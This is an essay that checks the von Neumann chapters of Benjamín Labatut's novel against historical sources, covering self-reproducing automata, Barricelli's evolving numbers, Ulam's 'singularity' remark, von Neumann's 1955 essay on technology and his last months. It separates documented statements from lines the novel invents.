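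Nobody could run von Neumann's self-reproducing machine in his lifetime. *From Idea to Reality* gives a 1955 estimate of about 200,000 cells for one machine and its description. Each cell has 29 possible states and so needs five bits, which means a straightforward simulation would take a million bits, about 24 times the entire memory of the IAS machine, not counting the space for the copy. The first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995.

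Klára Dán wrote to Burks that her husband began the manuscript in late September 1952 and worked on it until mid or late 1953. Burks found that he did little or nothing with it after that. Von Neumann had therefore put the project aside more than three years before he died, whereas Giannone's picture of him, taken from the novel, is of a man who spent his "final days obsessively theorizing" about self-replicating machines. Burks completed the design and published it in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death.

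In the manuscript, von Neumann also listed five questions about automata. He said he would prove that one automaton could build any other in a broad class, and that an automaton could build itself. The fifth question was whether automata could evolve from simple types to more complicated and efficient ones. He promised much less on this question because nobody had defined "efficiency" clearly enough.

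### "Explosive" machines and hungry locusts

The Marginalian's *The Mind in the Machine* quotes two speeches that Labatut gives von Neumann about what these machines might become. The first, about a threshold of complexity, comes almost entirely from von Neumann. It opens with the Hixon lecture and switches to the Illinois lectures halfway through.

| The novel | Von Neumann | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
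| "At its lower levels, complexity is probably degenerative" | "'complication' on its lower levels is probably degenerative" | Hixon, 1948 |
| "every automaton would only be able to produce less complicated ones" | "will only be able to produce less complicated ones" | Hixon, 1948 |
| "a certain level beyond which the phenomenon could become explosive" | "the phenomenon of synthesis, if properly arranged, can become explosive" | Illinois, 1949 |
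| "with unimaginable consequences" | nothing similar | |
| "offspring of higher and higher potentialities" | "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself" | Illinois, 1949 |

The central idea, that above a critical size each automaton could produce others more complex than itself, is von Neumann's. Labatut cut "if properly arranged" and added "with unimaginable consequences", and both changes make the threshold sound more dangerous. He similarly dropped the caution from Ulam's recollection about Hungary.

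He was much less sure of it than the speech suggests. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate. He also said none of this could "get out of the realm of vague statement" until somebody had defined complication correctly.

His proof alone doesn't imply an explosion either. A + B + C can build a machine more complicated than itself only if it is given a description of that machine. In evolution, the description would have to come from random errors, which von Neumann expected to be mostly lethal.

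In the second speech, von Neumann goes much further and imagines his automata evolving freely in "an ever-expanding digital cosmos". They pass through the stages of biological evolution at enormous speed, outnumber people and perhaps become "rivals to our own intelligence". Their progress is slow and silent at first, but then they burst into human life "like so many hungry locusts", fighting for their place in the world.

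No source for this speech has turned up outside the novel. When von Neumann discusses self-reproduction in the two sets of lectures, he doesn't mention locusts or rivalry with people, or predict that automata will outnumber them. He did write about mutation, and about machines producing more complex machines, so Labatut had some basis for the speech. But when von Neumann compared machines with human brains in the Illinois lectures, he heavily favoured the brain. He reckoned that the parts of the machines then under construction were about 5,000 times faster than neurons, but that the nervous system had a million times as many parts and could do about 200 times as much in an hour. He added that even this estimate was too generous to the machines.

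### Brenner, the gene and the space probes

Labatut chose a good witness for this theory in Sydney Brenner. The real Brenner, a South African biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2002, read the Hixon lecture in early 1952 and discussed it at length in interviews filmed in 1994. In Web of Stories' *Automata akin to living cells*, he describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, then reads out von Neumann's remark that the description does roughly the job of a gene. Von Neumann added that copying the description was the basic act of reproduction in living cells.

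Cells work broadly like this. Enzymes copy DNA without interpreting it, and other machinery reads the same DNA to make proteins, including those that do the copying and reading. In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp call von Neumann's designs "strikingly prescient". Von Neumann also recognized a limit to the comparison, since he thought a natural gene probably contained general cues rather than a complete description of the organism.

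In Web of Stories' *John von Neumann and the history of DNA and self-replication*, Brenner uses the theory to correct the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who said in *What Is Life?* that chromosomes contain both the plan of the future organism and the means to carry it out. Von Neumann's scheme shows that chromosomes contain a description of the means, not the means themselves, and that a cell with working machinery must already exist to read it. DNA alone in a test tube does nothing, just as the description φ(A + B + C) does nothing without the machine A + B + C.

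According to Brenner, James Watson and Francis Crick knew nothing of von Neumann's work, though a historian relying on published papers would think they had depended on it. He said the lecture "absolutely had no impact at all" among biologists. Brenner himself didn't make the connection until he saw Watson and Crick's model of DNA. Von Neumann worked out what any hereditary material would have to do. He said nothing about DNA's molecular structure, although The Marginalian credits him with anticipating its discovery.

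The novel's Brenner is less reliable on space travel. He says von Neumann imagined probes that would land on distant worlds, make copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies onwards. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever described a self-replicating machine for exploring or communicating between the stars. They credit the computer scientist Michael Arbib with the first such proposal in the scientific literature, in 1974, although science fiction writers had similar ideas earlier.

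The confusion comes from the name "von Neumann probes." In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilization would eventually fill the galaxy with such probes, so their absence from our solar system suggests that no such civilizations exist. According to *More Recent Developments*, he named them after the theory that had inspired him. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) also says that von Neumann never applied his ideas to space technology.

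### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli wanted to know whether evolution could produce complicated organisms by combining simple ones. He favoured symbiogenesis, the theory that a cell's genes descend from separate virus-like organisms that came to depend on each other. His *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* argues that experiments on bacteria or viruses could never settle such questions, because it would be hard to rule out other explanations of how they adapt. Numbers in a computer could evolve only by mutation and selection.

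Barricelli started on graph paper and came to Princeton in January 1953 to use the IAS machine at night, when it was free from defence work. In *Barricelli's Universe*, Dyson dates the first run to 10:38 p.m. on 3 March, with starting numbers taken from a shuffled pack of cards.

Barricelli's world was a single row of squares, each empty or holding a small whole number. In his first, hand-drawn version, a positive number copied itself that many squares to the right, and a negative number copied itself to the left. A 3 in square 1 would put a copy in square 4, and so would a −2 in square 6. When two different numbers collided like this, the rules put another number there as a mutation.

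These numbers reproduced, mutated and adapted, but Barricelli saw that they would never be anything more than single numbers. He therefore changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby, whose value determined where the copy went. Suppose a 2 in square 5 depends on the number two squares to its right, in square 7. If that number is −3, the 2 puts a copy of itself three squares to the left of square 5, in square 2. If square 7 is empty, the 2 can't reproduce. Numbers now survived only in groups whose members kept helping each other reproduce, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms.

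Groups of this kind formed by themselves on the Princeton computer. They repaired damage, exchanged numbers and suffered from parasites. Over thousands of generations, one dominant type replaced another. When Barricelli set successful types against each other, he concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive. In 1959 and 1960, on a computer in New York, he had them compete for space by playing a simple game called Tac Tix. Their play improved in several runs, but the results were inconsistent, and a parasite stopped the improvement in at least one run.

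Barricelli and von Neumann had solved different halves of the problem. Von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself even though none of its parts could, but he never saw one run or evolve. Barricelli watched his organisms evolve, but he had built copying into the laws of their world, and they couldn't construct anything. The novel's locusts combine the abilities of von Neumann's machines and Barricelli's organisms. Their "crossbreeding" is much closer to the way Barricelli's organisms swapped numbers than to the reproduction of von Neumann's machines, which have only one parent.

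In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google ran short random programs together in pairs and let them rewrite each other. Programs that copied themselves appeared and spread, although nobody had written one. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) repeats Barricelli's original experiments and extends them to two dimensions.

In the novel, Barricelli's work ends in a feud. His testimony, as quoted in The Millions, opens with "I'm not a madman even though they've called me one many times." Hedgecock's *Jousting with armageddon* describes a schism with von Neumann, whom Barricelli calls a "scoundrel". In Falltide's retelling, the two men had some unknown disagreement and von Neumann took away Barricelli's access to the computer.

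There is little evidence for such a break. *From Idea to Reality* covers Barricelli's career in some detail without mentioning a quarrel, and it reports that he returned to Princeton for more experiments in 1954 and 1956. If von Neumann did ban him after the first experiments, the ban did not last. The two men may still have disagreed, and by 1956 von Neumann had left for the Atomic Energy Commission in Washington.

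## What did von Neumann say about thinking machines and a singularity, and what did Labatut add?

Von Neumann wrote very little about machines that might outthink people. His reputation for predicting them depends largely on one sentence by Ulam, which isn't about such machines. Labatut gives him a much clearer prediction, whispered on his deathbed, which appears to be fiction.

### What Ulam remembered

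In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

The sentence doesn't mention computers, and Ulam doesn't say which of them chose the word "singularity". Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science, and quotes him as saying, "The interests of humanity may change." The two friends were discussing how technology might affect human life, and nothing in the passage suggests that machines would think in place of people.

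In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/z has a simple one at zero, where it grows without limit but in an orderly way. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero, where its behaviour is much less orderly. If z can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely many times in any region around zero, however small. The phrase "essential singularity" therefore suggests a future that nobody can calculate more than runaway growth, although Ulam may have meant nothing so exact.

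Ulam had been a close friend of von Neumann for more than twenty years and had no obvious reason to invent the conversation. But he gives no date for it, and in December 1957 he told Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the article "in haste" (Ulam, 1957). The exact wording is therefore weak evidence of what von Neumann said.

The idea people now attach to "singularity" came later. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized "singularity" for this kind of event in 1993, quoted Ulam's sentence but observed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

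The blog repost *a really interesting twitter thread* (2025) claims that von Neumann showed mathematically that self-improving machines are dangerous, and that he whispered on his deathbed, "The singularity is closer than you think." It gives no source for the whisper, and von Neumann published no such mathematics.

### Running out of room

*Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), an essay in the June issue of *Fortune* magazine, is a better guide to his views. He argued that the industrial revolution had been safe only because it had room to spread. Faster transport and communication had mostly led armies, companies and states to cover more ground in the same time, rather than do the same things faster, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. Now they were reaching the size of the earth, and he expected that by 1980 the resulting crisis would go far beyond earlier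 ones.

Nuclear weapons were von Neumann's most urgent example. A small invention could now decide a war before the other side could develop a countermeasure. He also discussed cheap nuclear energy and automation, describing computers as a better means of control, not as rivals to people.

One of his examples was the climate. He thought carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He thought people might also change the climate on purpose, for example by spreading dark material over polar ice to make it absorb more sunlight. He expected this power to tie countries' affairs together more closely than the threat of war had done, and warned that it could lead to new forms of warfare.

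Labatut's weather war therefore has a real basis. According to the New York Review of Books, forecasting was mainly about the possibility of such a war for von Neumann. The review also mentions ideas for exploding nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere. In a cover letter that Dyson quotes, von Neumann wrote that unstable weather could be controlled, "or at least directed", by releasing "perfectly practical amounts of energy". But forecasting was also a serious scientific project. In 1950 the meteorologist Jule Charney, von Neumann and their colleagues made the first computer forecasts on ENIAC, taking about a day to calculate a day's weather.

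In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz exposed a flaw in the hope of controlling the weather. If a small push can redirect the weather, a small measurement error can ruin the forecast, so nobody can know where the push will lead.

Von Neumann didn't think banning dangerous technologies would work. He argued that the sciences behind them were so intertwined that only an end to all technological progress would be enough. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces a passage in which he recommended "small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year. In the closing lines, printed in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he says humanity has come through similar tests before and asks for "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

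Labatut turned this essay into the farewell letter to Wigner, but von Neumann wrote it as a busy government official who, as far as he knew, had decades to live. According to Ulam, doctors found the first signs of his cancer in the summer of 1955, when the essay was already in print or close to it. His record as a forecaster was mixed. Ulam says his predictions about the Second World War were mostly right, but that after it he thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately. Ulam suspected that too much game theory had led him astray.

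### The computer and the brain

Yale invited von Neumann to give its Silliman Lectures in 1956, and he decided to compare computers with the nervous system. *Passing of a Great Mind*, his obituary in *Life* (Blair, 1957), describes him going up to his study to work on the text after his last visitor had left. He became too ill to deliver the lectures, and Yale published the unfinished manuscript in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*.

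Part of it repeats the Illinois lectures' comparison that electronic parts are faster than neurons, but the brain has far more parts. Von Neumann inferred that the brain must do many things at once, while a computer does one thing after another very quickly.

He also compared the precision of computers and nerves. Computers of the time handled numbers to about ten or twelve decimal places. A nerve signals a quantity, such as pressure on the skin, by how often it fires, which von Neumann estimated was accurate to only two or three places. Signalling this way is robust, since losing one pulse in a hundred changes the message by one per cent, whereas one wrong digit can turn a million into nine million. But it is bad for long calculations, because small errors build up. Multiplying fifty numbers that are each one per cent too high gives an answer that is 64 per cent too high.

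The brain therefore can't rely on the long chains of exact steps that computers use. Its methods must have "less logical and arithmetical depth than what we are normally used to" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2005). Von Neumann suggested that mathematics might be "a secondary language", built on the one the nervous system uses.

Getting from there to thinking machines was a considerable leap in 1956, though The New York Review of Books says it is not much of one. Von Neumann had given a reason to believe that brains work quite differently from the computers he knew how to build, and he could not say what the brain's own language was.

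Von Neumann seems to have thought that machines could do most of what brains do. Blair reports that he saw no reason in principle why someone might not one day build a machine that performed most of the brain's functions and reproduced itself. The physicist E. T. Jaynes remembered a 1948 talk in Princeton where someone objected that a mere machine could never really think. Von Neumann replied that if the objector would say precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did it.

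Some abilities may be hard to describe "precisely". In the Hixon lecture that same year, von Neumann suspected that the simplest full description of how people recognize similar shapes might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. If so, nobody could write a shorter set of rules for building a machine that does the same.

### The guarded room

Many of the unlikely details in the novel's hospital chapters are true. Von Neumann entered Walter Reed Army Medical Center in April 1956 and stayed there until he died on 8 February 1957. Blair confirms that Vincent Ford, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, worked full time as his assistant, and that eight airmen with top-secret clearance helped around the clock. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled seeing the Secretary of Defense, the service secretaries and the Chiefs of Staff gathered around von Neumann's bed.

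Blair says the airmen were there to help. The New York Review of Books says they were there in case he let secrets slip, which is also a plausible reason for choosing men with that clearance. Labatut's Ford says the military wanted whatever ideas were still in von Neumann's head and saw him as "the goose and the golden eggs".

Here the novel departs from the historical record. The military clears a whole floor and connects von Neumann to a machine that looks like a huge car engine and smells of burned hair. Ford hears von Neumann scream in the night. In the morning, Ford sees a blackened hand covered in pale spots, as if from electrodes.

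The standard biographies describe no such treatment. Blair writes that drugs "prevented Von Neumann from experiencing pain", but he was writing an obituary for a popular magazine weeks after the death and was unlikely to report anything worse. His account is therefore weak evidence that von Neumann died peacefully, though its weakness doesn't make the machine more believable.

In the novel, Marina asks her father how he can calmly consider killing millions of people and yet be unable to face his own death. The real Marina von Neumann Whitman told much the same story, and recalled him answering that this was entirely different. Dyson quotes another of her memories, in which her father told her that the illness had reached his brain and asked her to test him on sums like seven plus four. After a few minutes she couldn't bear it and left the room.

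### The priest and the prayer straps

Von Neumann's turn to religion was also real. Blair quotes him telling Klára that he wanted a priest who would be "intellectually compatible". He found one in Anselm Strittmatter, a Benedictine monk.

The people who knew von Neumann disagreed about why he converted. His brother Nicholas, whom Dyson quotes, believed he wanted someone to discuss the classics with, and thought it inconceivable that he could "turn overnight into a devout Catholic". Marina recalled him saying more than once that Catholicism was difficult to live in but the best religion to die in. The Hedgehog Review (2023) attributes the conversion to fear of death. Strittmatter's recollection supports that reading, because he said von Neumann remained terrified even after receiving the sacraments.

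Labatut adds a scene in which Wigner finds von Neumann drunk, shirtless and sobbing as he struggles to put on tefillin, the leather straps and small boxes of scripture that observant Jews wear for prayer. Wigner asks what has become of the rational man he knew. No known account by Wigner describes this, and Blair says von Neumann had never practised Judaism. Von Neumann's actual request for a suitably learned priest suggests he was still trying to reason about his situation.

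Steingart rejects the assumption behind that question. She argues that Labatut draws a sharp line between reason and religious faith, although historians of science have shown that the line was very blurred before the twentieth century and has never become completely clear. She also objects to his use of a stock character, the mathematician who goes mad on reaching the limits of reason. She says mental illness is no more common among mathematicians than among doctors, teachers or plumbers, but cites no figures.

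The course of von Neumann's illness supports her. Blair writes that his spells of melancholy grew more frequent in May 1956. In June the doctors announced that the cancer had begun to spread, and his mind began to fail. The spreading cancer and the knowledge that he was dying are enough to explain his distress without Gödel's theorems, which he had known for 25 years.

### The whispered answer

Just before Labatut's von Neumann stops speaking altogether, he is asked one last question, what a machine would need before it could think and act as people do. After a long silence, he whispers that it would have to grow rather than be built. It would also have to understand language, to read, write and speak, and to play like a child.

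No known source for this answer predates 2023. Blair, who gathered friends' memories within weeks of von Neumann's death, doesn't mention it. In the novel, von Neumann falls silent after giving the answer, which is also doubtful. Dyson quotes Ulam as saying that he read Thucydides to von Neumann in Greek a few days before the death, and that von Neumann corrected his occasional mistakes.

The answer has nevertheless begun to circulate as a real quotation. The Marginalian makes it fairly clear that Labatut is speaking through von Neumann, but Marginal Revolution, after calling the book fictionalized, introduces the lines about language and play as "what von Neumann said on his death bed". Anyone who read only the end of that post would take the lines as history.

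Alan Turing has a much better claim to these ideas than von Neumann. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he proposed making a machine like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He ended by suggesting two ways to start, which were to teach the machine an abstract game such as chess or to teach it to understand and speak English. Turing's programme therefore included growth, language and play, and Labatut gave von Neumann something very close to it, whether or not he had the paper in mind.

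Only the line about growing has a basis in von Neumann's own work. If the simplest description of an ability is the brain that has it, engineers can't just write the ability down and need another way to produce it, which von Neumann never specified.

With this answer, the book has von Neumann foresee the systems in its final part. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games and then had it improve by playing against itself. In 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. (Issues in Science and Technology credits this result to AlphaZero, a slightly later program.) "Grow, not be built" is a fair description of such systems, because engineers design the training and the skill develops during it. The line about language was hardly a forecast, since ChatGPT had been available for almost a year when Labatut published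 the book.

Barbour explains that play matters so much in the book because the book treats games as the most human of activities, requiring creativity and cunning as well as calculation. But AlphaGo plays millions of games to get better at winning, while children often change the rules or play with no winner.

Labatut also had a real connection between von Neumann and AlphaGo to draw on. Go is a finite zero-sum game for two players, so von Neumann's 1928 theorem covers it. Because both players see the whole board, neither needs to choose moves at random, and a best way to play must exist, though nobody can calculate it. AlphaGo's programmers were searching for good approximations to this best way to play, a concept von Neumann had helped to define.

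### Labatut and the machines

Labatut's own position on AI is less definite than the whisper. In a passage that Nautilus quotes, he calls it "a future that inspires hope and horror" and describes one camp that wants to welcome it and another that wants to keep it out of reach, without choosing between them. His 2024 essay for Harper's Magazine, "The Gods of Logic", opens with the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which suggests that, as a writer, he is more interested in the horror than the hope.

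The critic Garrett Biggs objected in 2023 that the story of AI was too unfinished to moralize about. By late 2026, though, AI systems were helping to build their successors, writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. People have to judge this development before they know how it ends.

The political theorist Jordan Ecker argues in *Inhuman Intelligence*, an essay in the Cleveland Review of Books, that Labatut fears the arrival of an alien intelligence without noticing that one already governs us. He means capital, as Beverley Best interprets it in *The Automatic Fetish* (2024), her study of the third volume of Marx's *Capital*.

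Ecker's main example is profit. In Marx's theory, all profit ultimately comes from workers' labour. Yet each company has a good reason to replace workers with machines, because that cuts its costs and lets it undersell its rivals. When they all do so, they shrink the source of profit for everyone, a result nobody chose. Ecker concludes that society follows a logic that is coherent but not human.

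The example depends on a theory of value that most economists reject, but the general point doesn't, since competition can drive people towards results that none of them wants. Calling this an intelligence is harder to justify. A market can coordinate millions of people without having any aim of its own, and even Ecker sometimes says only that capital "resembles" an inhuman intelligence. An existing danger from capital also doesn't make a new danger from AI any smaller, especially when competing companies are building the machines.

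Ecker also takes his von Neumann from the novel, as a man who "sought to make humanity superfluous". The views in von Neumann's 1955 essay are closer to Ecker's own position. Von Neumann wrote that the crisis came from technology outgrowing the world's geography and political organization, not from accidents or human errors.
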